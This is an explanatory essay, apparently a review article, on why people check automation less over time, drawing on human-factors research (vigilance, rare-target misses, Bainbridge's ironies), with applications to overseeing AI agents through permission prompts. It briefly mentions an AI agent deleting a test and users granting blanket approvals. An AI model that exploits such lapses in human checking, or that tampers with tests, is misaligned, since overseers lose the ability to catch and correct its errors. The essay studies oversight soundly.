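# Convenience and the decline of human checking: why people stop monitoring labour-saving automation, and what follows for AI systems

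## The argument that convenience ends monitoring

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it stays on to watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried about this arrangement for more than forty years, first in industrial plants and aircraft and now wherever people use AI. They have repeatedly found that people tend to check a machine less when it is usually right. A common argument about AI treats this tendency as human nature and concludes that convenient AI systems will end up running with hardly anyone watching them.

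The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a small example in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an article for the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee was testing Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task in many steps with little human input between them. Before a potentially harmful action, Claude Code showed Lee a permission prompt asking him to approve it. Lee often did not understand what the agent was about to do or why, and approving one command after another "quickly got annoying", so he started giving the agent blanket permission for many common commands.

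Anthropic notes that many users set up such blanket rules "for convenience", and the software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) said she usually approves specific commands but understands the temptation to approve everything at once. Lee's account, though, mixes tedium with not understanding the commands. Only the tedium has to do with effort, since a person who does not understand a command cannot check it, however willing they are.

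### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People prefer less effort to more, other things being equal.
2. Checking a machine's work takes effort, and the benefit of checking is rarely visible.
3. Convenient tools remove the work but leave the checking.
4. So people check less as they go on using a tool.
5. Checking falls below the level that the tool's errors warrant.
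6. So AI systems in wide use will run largely unmonitored.

The claims about effort, and the prediction that checking falls with use, are mostly psychological. Suppose a tool gets 98 outputs in 100 right. Someone who checks them all will find no error 98 times, though each check takes effort. Even the two useful checks may not feel very rewarding, since the harm they prevented never happened.

The claim that labour-saving tools still leave people to do the checking is partly an old description of technology. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described the "classic" approach to automating industrial processes as one that leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Similarly, when an AI agent writes a thousand lines of code, the user doesn't have to type them, but somebody still has to read them or decide not to.

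Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that the real risk of AI chatbots is that users do not check the chatbots' work. A gloomier version of the argument adds loss of skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the abilities that checking requires, so a person might check as often as before but catch fewer errors. World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes a similar point, that each round of delegation slightly weakens the next round of oversight.

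Measurements of behaviour alone cannot establish that checking falls *too far*, because that claim is about how much checking is warranted. One also needs to know how often the tool fails and how much harm a failure does.

The conclusion about AI in wide use is a claim about society, so it also requires that nobody else takes over the checking that individual users stop doing. The six steps do not state this premise. Some writers reach the same conclusion by arguing from competition. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors warned in 2024, in a passage that Lee quotes in Understanding AI, that organisations might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose out to competitors. Such competition would put pressure even on people who do not mind checking.

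### Terms

Writers on this subject use several terms with overlapping meanings, which causes some of their disagreement. The table defines each term as used here.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, or checking | Looking at what an automated system does or produces closely enough to notice an error and act on it | A programmer reads an agent's changes, sees that it has deleted a test, and restores the test |
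| Oversight | The whole arrangement by which people can notice, stop and correct a system's errors, of which one person's monitoring is a part | At a bank, clerks look at automated payments, auditors sample them, and managers can reverse them |
| Catch rate | The share of a system's errors that the person or program checking it detects | An editor who finds 8 of the 10 false citations in an AI-written draft has a catch rate of 80% |
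| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or its silence, in place of one's own search for evidence | A driver follows the navigation system's route without looking at the road signs |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it | A writer leaves in a misspelling that the spell-checker did not underline |
| Commission error | Acting on an automated system's wrong advice | A writer accepts the spell-checker's wrong correction |
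| Complacency | Monitoring a system less than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant | A nurse stops checking a drug pump that has given two wrong doses this week |
| Over-reliance | Accepting a system's output in cases where it is wrong and the person could have known | A programmer trained in security accepts code with an obvious security hole |

Monitoring, as defined here, requires more than activity. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, some of whom stayed busy in a session without examining anything. One described long exchanges in which the user mostly wrote "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A log of that session would show a lot of human involvement, whereas a person who reads carefully for ten minutes may leave almost no trace. Catch rate is a better measure than logged activity,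 but to calculate it researchers have to know where the errors are, which usually means planting them.

Oversight includes more than monitoring, and the law has begun to require that it be effective. The World Economic Forum explains that a token human review does not satisfy European data protection law's limits on purely automated decisions. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data. The EU's AI Act separately requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Both laws therefore depend on a human capacity that, according to the argument from convenience, will fade.

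The concepts of omission and commission errors come from aviation research. *Automation*, psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, such as tracking a target and responding when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this advice an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never did.

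Two details of this experiment complicate the usual reading. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%. And although the aid caused a new kind of mistake, the students who had it did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it.

Over-reliance describes what a person does, not how they feel about the machine. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress this and separate over-reliance from trust, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the two "misuse" and "disuse". Appropriate reliance requires telling right outputs from wrong ones, so researchers cannot measure over-reliance by counting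 how often people agree with a machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system may score well while merely complying with it.

### Why a fall in checking is not yet complacency

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) briefly defines complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". This definition assumes that there is an optimal level of monitoring, and checking everything is seldom optimal.

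Suppose an accountant checks every entry a new program makes and finds that one in ten is wrong. A year later the program has improved, one entry in two thousand is wrong, each mistake costs a few pounds to correct, and the accountant checks one entry in twenty. Checking has fallen by 95%, but nothing so far suggests complacency. The same fall would suggest complacency if the error rate had stayed at one in ten and the accountant had simply got used to the program. It would also be harder to justify if the entries were drug doses. A missed error isn't enough to show complacency, because anyone who sensibly checks one entry in twenty will miss any errors in the other nineteen.

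To show complacency, a researcher needs to know how often the system fails, how serious a missed failure would be, and how much time and effort a check takes, as well as how much the person looked. Studies that record only how much people looked support the claim that checking falls with use, but they don't establish whether it falls too far.

The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that both sorts of decline occur. One participant examined the system's work at first and stopped after concluding that it was doing a good job. Another would not use AI output directly for high-priority work but accepted it readily when little was at stake. Both checked as much as they thought was worthwhile. A third knew that lapses in checking were bad and called them "more of a discipline problem", while a fourth might not notice them when busy. Interviews with twelve people about their own habits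 cannot show which pattern is most common. The researchers define effective oversight as recognising when closer evaluation is needed and re-engaging at the right moment, which does not require constant scrutiny.

Another objection is to the vocabulary itself. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that words such as "complacency" and "over-reliance" imply a cause before anyone has investigated it. They cite the psychologist Neville Moray's complaint that talk of complacency blames the operator when the fault often lies in the tool. Their counterexample is an alerting tool tuned to miss very little. Such a tool usually produces more false alarms, and the time the operator spends dismissing them leaves less for finding whatever the tool overlooked. The operator then misses something without having trusted the tool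 or slackened. The warning is fair, because an omission error shows that a person missed something the machine did not flag, but not why they missed it.

### Four positions and what they dispute

Few writers deny that people often check a tool less once it is familiar. Writers disagree about why this happens and how much it matters, and their views fall into four broad positions.

The six steps are based on the *effort* position, which is that people stop checking because it is work they would rather not do.

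According to the *attention* position, people fail to monitor automation even when they try, because they are bad at attending to rare events and competing tasks. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey give attention the central role. They found complacency among both experts and beginners when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

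Defenders of *sensible delegation* reply that it is often right to check less when a tool has proved reliable or when mistakes do little harm.

The fourth position, *relocated oversight*, is that organisations may move oversight elsewhere when individuals stop checking. They can limit what a system can reach, test its output, or use automated checkers, which are programs (often AI models) that review another system's actions in place of a person. Lee fits this position despite granting blanket permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of open research problems, includes material for both sides. It records warnings from two AI companies that users who get used to permission prompts start approving them without scrutiny. It also cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more automatically but interrupt their agents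 more often, which suggests that oversight changes form with experience.

The positions differ on four questions, the first of which is what causes the decline in checking. Different causes call for different remedies. Quicker checks should help people who skip them to avoid effort, but will help less when someone's attention has drifted after an hour of uneventful watching. A person who has cut back on checking for good reasons mainly needs accurate information about how often the tool fails.

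It is also disputed whether the decline occurs in real use and causes harm there. Students in a laboratory have little to lose by missing a gauge. Pilots and doctors have training and colleagues, and their careers are at stake, which might keep them checking, but they also have far longer to get used to a machine. Any harm has to be weighed against the tool's benefits, as in Skitka's experiment.

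It is also unclear whether people would accept the measures needed to prevent the decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate points of friction in the software, staff rotation, and training to recognise fatigue. All of these take time, which people usually adopted the tool to save.

Last, it is unclear whether individual neglect adds up across society. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises arguments about AI risk for assuming that people will not pay attention, when the public and governments have reacted to recent advances. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that many organisations may buy the same AI system. A colleague may still catch a mistake that one clerk overlooks, but if every hospital in a region uses the same system and has relaxed the same checks, the same error can pass through all of them.

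## First position: people stop checking because checking is work

The effort position rests on the "law of less work", which the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943. It says that if an animal can get the same reward in two ways, and both have worked equally well and equally often, the animal will gradually learn to choose the less laborious one. Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion* quotes a bolder claim from 1949, by the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, that "the urge to minimize effort" motivates all of a person's behaviour all of the time. Zipf's claim is hard to reconcile with people who climb mountains for fun. The argument about AI relies only on Hull's law, which applies only when the rewards are equal and so allows for people who work hard to get something better.

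Hull was writing about physical work, but psychologists soon assumed that the same was true of thinking. In 1954 Gordon Allport used the idea to explain prejudice, arguing that people overgeneralise because it takes less effort, and that effort is disagreeable "except in the area of our most intense interests". In 1981 Shelley Taylor described people as "cognitive misers", who think as little as they can. Kool, McGuire and colleagues point out in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010) that researchers had used the principle to explain all sorts of findings about mental work but had apparently never tested it directly.

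### The demand selection experiments

Kool and colleagues designed a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options that differ only in how much thinking they require. In the main version, participants saw two face-down decks on a screen and picked a card from either, revealing a coloured digit. If the digit was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. They did not know that the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other. Anyone who kept picking from the second deck had to switch rules on most cards, which takes mental effort.

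Over 500 turns, the 43 participants chose the steadier deck 68% of the time on average, and 36 of them chose it more often than the other. They weren't trying to finish early, because the experimenters had told them that the session would last an hour whatever they did. They weren't just avoiding mistakes either, because the 14 people who made more mistakes on the steadier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they hadn't noticed any difference between the decks, even after the experimenters explained it, but they had chosen the steadier one 71% of the time.

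The behaviour of those twelve people lends some support to the effort position, though the sample is small. It suggests that people can drift towards less work without deciding to. A programmer who reads a little less of an AI agent's code each week may never have chosen to stop reading it. Another experiment, with 24 people and a task involving letters, found no preference for the easier option in the first five-minute run but a strong one by the third. This fits the claim that checking falls as people keep using a tool, since they have to learn which option is easier before they can favour it.

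In one version, the task was a kind of checking. Sixteen people judged whether completed subtractions were right, and half of them were wrong by one or two. Participants could choose between problems that required carrying a digit and problems that did not. The harder problems took about 2.0 seconds each and the easier ones 1.2, and participants chose the easier ones 73% of the time. Nobody showed a reliable preference for the harder problems. So people do avoid demanding checks when easier ones are available. But these participants could not skip checking, and half the answers they checked were wrong. The experiment therefore did not test the situation of someone using a reliable AI tool, who can skip checking and will rarely find an error.

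Later researchers have found a similar preference in larger groups. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the less demanding option 65% of the time, and those with higher IQ scores avoided effort slightly more. But *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports that people were fairly indifferent when two tasks were close in difficulty.

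The preference for the easier option is real but moderate. People in these experiments still chose the harder option about a third of the time, with nothing to gain from it. Taken at face value, these results imply that people will check less, but not that they will stop checking.

### Handing mental work to machines

People also use physical actions or external aids to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as setting a reminder on a phone. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed this behaviour in 2016 under the name *cognitive offloading*. Kool and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on information in front of them when they could have held it in memory.

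Offloading is often a good idea. Someone who writes a shopping list will probably forget less than someone who relies on memory. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) summarises the research as showing that external aids can improve immediate performance while changing how people remember, reason and allocate their effort. A shopping list records what its owner decided to buy, whereas an AI system may also make the decision. The worry is that people will also leave it to the system to judge whether its work is right. People can hand over work and still check it, so evidence that they readily hand over work is only indirect evidence that they will stop checking.

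Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka applied the cognitive miser account to automation in the 1990s. They argued that people use an automated aid as a mental shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves. A pilot might follow a rule such as "if the aid is silent, nothing is wrong", which takes far less effort than reading every gauge. Relying on such rules would lead to both omission and commission errors.

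Both kinds of error appeared in Skitka's flight simulator, but the errors alone do not show why the students made them. The students who missed events were also tracking a target. They may have been saving effort or had no attention to spare.

### Wiener, Joy and Wu

Writers about technology have long warned that people will lose control of convenient machines. Most of these writers give a reason other than the effort of checking, though their warnings can sound similar to that argument.

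In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that machines act so much faster than people that we may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, and our criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a car that hits a wall before the driver can react, which can happen even to a driver who is watching the road closely. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. People who are willing to check may therefore still fail to intervene in time if the right information reaches them too late.

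Wiener came closer to the argument from effort in a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.* In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) quotes, he warned that the future would demand ever more of people's intelligence and would not be "a comfortable hammock" in which robots wait on them. The warning implies that some people find the prospect of such comfort tempting.

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a prediction that humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that it would have to accept all their decisions. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

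In Kaczynski's account, people let machines make more decisions because the machines make better ones. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running become too complicated for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This account doesn't require laziness or competition between firms, and each step might be sensible when people take it. If the account is right, it supports the conclusion that people will stop overseeing machines, but not the premise that they stop because checking takes effort.

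In *The Tyranny of Convenience*, a New York Times essay, the law professor Tim Wu defines convenience as "more efficient and easier ways of doing personal tasks" and argues that it can override what people think they want. Wu prefers to brew coffee, for example, but instant coffee is so convenient that he hardly ever does. By the same reasoning, people might sincerely want to check an AI system's work and still not do it.

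*The Tyranny of Convenience* (2018) also suggests that people get used to speed and then lose patience with anything that still takes as much work as it used to. This fits checking even better, because reading a report carefully takes about as long as it did before AI. When writing the report took two days, an hour of reading was a small addition. Now that a draft takes two minutes, the same hour is nearly the whole job and may feel much more burdensome. This mechanism is plausible, but the essay is about consumer goods and offers examples rather than measurements.

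### Why checking would be the effort people cut

Even if people always prefer less effort, they may not save it by checking less. They could instead write shorter instructions for the tool, give it fewer tasks, leave out the finishing touches, or stop using a tool whose output is tedious to check. Skipping a check may also create more work later, which gives a programmer who will have to repair the code a selfish reason to read it now.

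The argument therefore needs to add something about the rewards of checking. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, set out a general formula for decisions about effort. A person adds up the value of each possible outcome, weighted by how likely it is given the effort, and then adds the value of the effort itself, which is whatever is rewarding about it minus its cost. Applied to a single check, this becomes roughly:

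net value of a check = (*p* × *c* × *L*) + *r* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* is the checker's catch rate, and *L* is the loss the checker avoids by catching an error. *r* is the enjoyment of checking, and *k* is the effort it takes.

Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time and an employee catches 80% of its errors. About one check in 62 will find an error. If an uncaught error costs the company £200, each check is worth an average of £3.20 to the company. But the employee may suffer only a telling-off, which they would pay £10 to avoid, so the same check is worth 16p to them. If they would pay 50p to avoid the effort of checking, they will skip it. An employee who had to pay the £200 themselves would carry on checking, even if they disliked the effort just as much.

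So whether people check depends on how the effort compares with what they personally stand to lose by not checking. That loss is often small, for three reasons. Employers seldom reward a check that finds nothing, and most checks of a good tool find nothing. The harm from a missed error may appear months later, perhaps in another department, when nobody can tell which skipped check was responsible. And most skipped checks do no harm, because the output was right.

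Together these features come close to meeting the condition in Hull's law. Someone who accepts a tool's output at once and someone who checks it first will get the same result nearly every time, so the two habits are rewarded almost equally, and accepting takes less work. The more reliable the tool, the closer the rewards are to equal. This is probably the best version of the effort position, because it explains why checking should decline most with reliable tools, without assuming that people are unusually lazy or careless.

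Kool and colleagues also found that modest rewards can overcome people's reluctance to make a mental effort. They had people play a simple game on a grid of 88 squares, which players could win by filling every square or by clearing them all. Partway through many games the board changed, so that a player who had been filling it might find it nearly empty. Switching goals was then the quicker way to win, but it took some mental adjustment. Unpaid players kept to the slower goal in 43% of these cases, but chose the slower goal only 34% of the time at the start of a game, when they had no plan to abandon. Players who earned one or ten cents per completed game kept to the slower goal 32% of the time and chose it at the start 30% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

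If a few cents can remove the reluctance to make a mental effort in tasks like this, the reluctance is weak, and people who skip checks at work may need only a modest reason to do them. But the players earned money for every game they finished. It is harder to pay people for careful checking, because a careful check usually has the same result as no check.

The effort position is therefore most convincing where errors are rare and harm somebody else after a delay, as when a clerk approves an automated decision about a stranger's benefits. It is less convincing where the user soon notices and suffers from the error, as a traveller does after following bad directions.

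### People who like effort

The formula also allows checking to be rewarding in itself, and there is good evidence that effort sometimes is. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people and animals tend to avoid effort, but argue that they sometimes value it too. People value furniture they assembled themselves more than identical ready-made furniture. They give more to a charity when the fundraising event is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. Rats and children rewarded for hard work later work harder at unrelated tasks, as if they had learned to expect reward from effort.

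People also differ in how much they seek out and enjoy demanding thought, a stable trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. People high in this trait need less incentive to think hard, and some choose difficult tasks for pleasure. If enough users were like this, one might expect them to keep checking even when nobody paid them to.

Defenders of the effort position can reasonably reply that checking a machine's output offers few of the rewards that make effort worthwhile. Kool and colleagues compare someone doing a crossword to a weightlifter, because both find the effort a burden but get something from it that outweighs the burden. The law of less work applies when such rewards are absent or equal. The person who checks has not made anything, so they have little reason to feel the pride that people take in furniture they built themselves. Inzlicht and colleagues themselves note that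 more of the evidence concerns the value of what effort produces than the value of effort itself. They add that effort feels meaningless when an effortless alternative is obvious. Someone using an AI tool always has such an alternative, because they can accept the output unchecked.

A high need for cognition may not help much either. In *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?*, Raymond Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht found that people with a higher need for cognition chose effortful tasks more often, but the correlation was only 0.16. Someone who likes solving problems may also find little to enjoy in repeatedly confirming that a tool has solved them.

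Another result from the same research fits the effort position less well. Across 12 studies, people chose between a mental task and doing nothing, and overall they did not avoid the task. In two of the studies, participants could either do the Stroop task themselves or watch the computer do it. The task involves seeing colour words printed in other colours and naming the colour of the print. Participants chose to do it themselves 63% of the time in one study and 67% in the other. If people simply wanted less effort, they should have chosen to watch.

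This doesn't suggest that people will keep monitoring automation. Monitoring is roughly watching a machine do a task, which these participants liked less than doing the task themselves. They also became less willing to make an effort as the studies went on, and in a laboratory version with 100 turns they chose the Stroop task over a blank screen only 40% of the time. Real users can also look away, which the rules of the studies did not allow. The researchers excluded 780 of the 2,311 people recruited because they admitted to doing something else during the study, such as looking at their phones. With everybody included, the overall preference for effort disappeared.

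Boredom may therefore explain some of what looks like laziness. The psychologist Nathalie André offers another explanation in Neuroscience News. She argues that people avoid *wasted* effort, and that effort itself is neither good nor bad, like spending money. She points out that ten-month-old infants try harder after watching an adult persevere, and that six-year-olds smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. On this view, too, people would stop checking a reliable tool, because a check that finds nothing feels like a waste.

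The two accounts imply different ways to keep people checking. If the effort itself puts people off, quicker checks should help, and experiments can test this by varying how much effort checking takes. If people object to wasted effort, they may give up even a quick check that never seems to find anything, and showing them the errors their checks have caught would help more.

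## Second position: attention fails even when people try

Both of those explanations assume that people could check a machine well if they wanted to. Many human-factors researchers doubt this. They think a designer who asks someone to watch for rare faults should expect them to do it badly, however conscientious that person is.

### Mackworth's clock

The research began when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen watching radar screens were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). The airmen had good reasons to look carefully, so laziness was not an obvious explanation.

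Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job, the Clock Test. People watched the pointer of a clock-like device move in single steps and reported its rare double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session, and then more gradually. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the *vigilance decrement*. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* (2022), even highly motivated people found it difficult to stay attentive for the whole test without making mistakes.

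Mackworth also found that people did better with shorter watches, breaks, feedback on their performance and, for a while, amphetamines. The benefits of rest and stimulants suggest a limit on attention. Feedback is harder to interpret, because it may just make people care more about doing well.

Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) describes one group of theories, which hold that watching is demanding work that uses up mental resources. Other psychologists blame monotony, which lets the mind wander. *The vigilance decrement*, another 2025 review, finds no good agreement on how changes in vigilance affect people's ability to detect signals, although the decline is well established.

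The Clock Test resembles supervising an AI agent for an afternoon more than it resembles reading a two-page draft. The supervisor, waiting for the agent to do something wrong, is in much the same position as a radar operator. A two-page draft takes too little time to read for much of a vigilance decrement to develop.

### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, or rare-target effect.

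For someone checking a reliable AI tool, the tool's errors are the rare targets. The formula for the value of a check assumes that the catch rate *c* does not depend on the error rate *p*. If the rare-target effect carries over to AI output, *c* falls as *p* falls, so a check on a very reliable tool is worth less than the formula suggests, even to someone who enjoys checking.

A more reliable tool will usually still be safer. At the miss rates Wolfe's group found, people would miss 35 targets in a thousand images containing 500, but only three in a thousand images containing ten. But the advantage may disappear when targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27%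 of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If those cut-offs were the actual frequencies, players would miss an item of the more common kind about 0.8 times per thousand searches and one of the rarer kind about 1.1 times. This comparison is rough, since the rarer items may have been harder to recognise.

Wolfe also tested the effect on professionals. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes slipping 100 sets of breast images, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a Boston hospital over nine months. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. A group of radiologists who read all 100 cases in one session, where cancer was common, missed 12%. The second group may have looked harder because a special session feels like a test, so rarity might not account for the whole difference. David Gur and colleagues had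 earlier found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy in a laboratory study of radiology.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they try harder, so a decision to save effort does not fully explain the effect. They do answer "nothing there" more quickly after a long run of empty images, but Wolfe argues that they have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts to make people search harder, with disappointing results. Researchers have used eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, and have made them wait before answering, but the effect persisted. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets.

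Rewards have a similarly limited influence. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect.

Becker and colleagues did find a way to help people detect rare targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays, many or all of which contained a T, and told them afterwards where it was. The students also spent about a quarter of a second longer on displays without a T, which might suggest a more thorough search. But eye tracking in a later experiment showed that the extra displays drew people's eyes more readily to items that resembled the target, and did not make people inspect more items. This result is hard to explain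 by effort, because people found more targets without examining more items.

A third explanation has little to do with effort or attention. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 adults search 1,400 displays for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, birds and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, people missed a much larger share of the tools when tools were rare than when they were common. With it, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Evidently people had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

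| Searchers | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe's group, 2005 | 7% | 30% (1 image in 100) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | 10% | 31% (1 in 50) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with correction key | 4% | 10% (1 in 50) |
| Volunteers searching luggage, in Scientific American | 20% | 40% (1 in 50) |
| Radiologists, in Scientific American | 12% | 30% (normal clinic) |

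A user who taps "approve" on one permission prompt after another could easily make the same mistake and notice it a second too late. An undo button would then help if the agent's action was reversible. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that radiologists miss things because they rush, since they typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

### The flight simulation of 1993

The experiments on clocks and luggage involved no automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) describe their paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, as providing the first empirical evidence that automation itself can make people monitor badly.

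Forty people took part in a flight simulation on a personal computer, in four 30-minute sessions. They had to perform a tracking task and manage the aircraft's fuel by hand. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, but it did not detect all of them, so the participants had to look out for the ones it missed.

For some participants, the researchers kept the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) constant, either high or low. For others, they alternated it between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant groups were catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those whose routine kept changing.

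The researchers also had people monitor the systems with no tracking or fuel management to do. People then caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant.

This last result is hard for the effort position to explain. If people neglect reliable automation simply because they dislike checking it, they should also have neglected it when they had nothing else to do, since ignoring the gauges is still less work than reading them. Instead, the problem appeared when monitoring had to compete with other tasks, as one would expect if people have limited attention to divide.

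Defenders of the effort position can reasonably reply that when monitoring is the only task, the alternative is doing nothing, and Wu and colleagues found that people do not reliably prefer that to mental work. When participants have two other tasks, each look at the gauges takes time and effort from something they also want to do well. On this view, people ration effort between tasks and give the least to the one that seems to need it least. That is close to the attention position. The remaining disagreement is about whether participants *could* have kept up all three tasks with a strong enough reason.

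The result also seems to conflict with Mackworth's. People watching his clock had nothing else to do, and they still got worse. Session length may explain the difference, since Mackworth's sessions lasted two hours and these lasted 30 minutes. If so, someone who gives an AI agent their full attention for 20 minutes may monitor it well, while someone who answers email as it runs may not, and neither is likely to do well by the end of a long afternoon.

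### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge used findings like Mackworth's to argue that the usual way of automating a plant gives the operator an impossible job. The argument has roughly these steps.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets an arbitrary collection of what is left, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an alarm system has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails.
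3. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, although the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.
4. Taking over requires skill and a detailed sense of what the process is currently doing. People acquire and maintain both by controlling the process, which the operator no longer does.
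5. The operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than normal.
6. Automation therefore leaves the operator with a task that only someone still controlling the process could perform.

Bainbridge supports the fourth step by noting that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A person who takes over suddenly from a machine has no such preparation. Bainbridge also thought that the first generation of people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would lack. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore require the most spending on training.

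The second step is too strong, because Bainbridge calls monitoring "humanly impossible". Mackworth's participants became about 10% less accurate in half an hour, which is a serious decline in a radar operator but does not make monitoring impossible. The rest of the argument still holds, since even an operator with perfect concentration would be out of practice and too slow to follow the computer's decisions.

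Two of Bainbridge's examples also count against the effort position. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log of readings to force them to pay attention, but people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". Operators who do this put in the effort of checking without monitoring anything. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual, even though this meant more work. Bainbridge describes monitoring as very boring but very responsible, and suggests that operators also value their skill and the status it gives them. The night-shift example is only one anecdote, but it fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that many people would rather do a task than watch a computer do it.

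Blaming the operator makes little sense if the job is impossible. Parasuraman and Riley call the designer's side of the problem "automation abuse", meaning automating tasks without properly considering the effects on the people involved. The operator's role is then a by-product of whatever the designer chose to automate.

Later researchers called the difficulty in Bainbridge's fourth step the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. People who have been monitoring a process are worse at taking control of it, because they have lost skill or lost track of what is happening. The problem affects even people who notice a fault at once. Suppose an AI agent has written most of a company's billing software, and one morning the software charges every customer twice. The programmer in charge may notice within minutes but still need days to fix the fault, because they never learned how the software works.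 Mitchell and colleagues apply the same idea to overseeing AI agents in general.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined the research on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap. An operator who doesn't look at a gauge and one who follows bad advice without looking for contrary evidence both give too little attention to information that would reveal the error.

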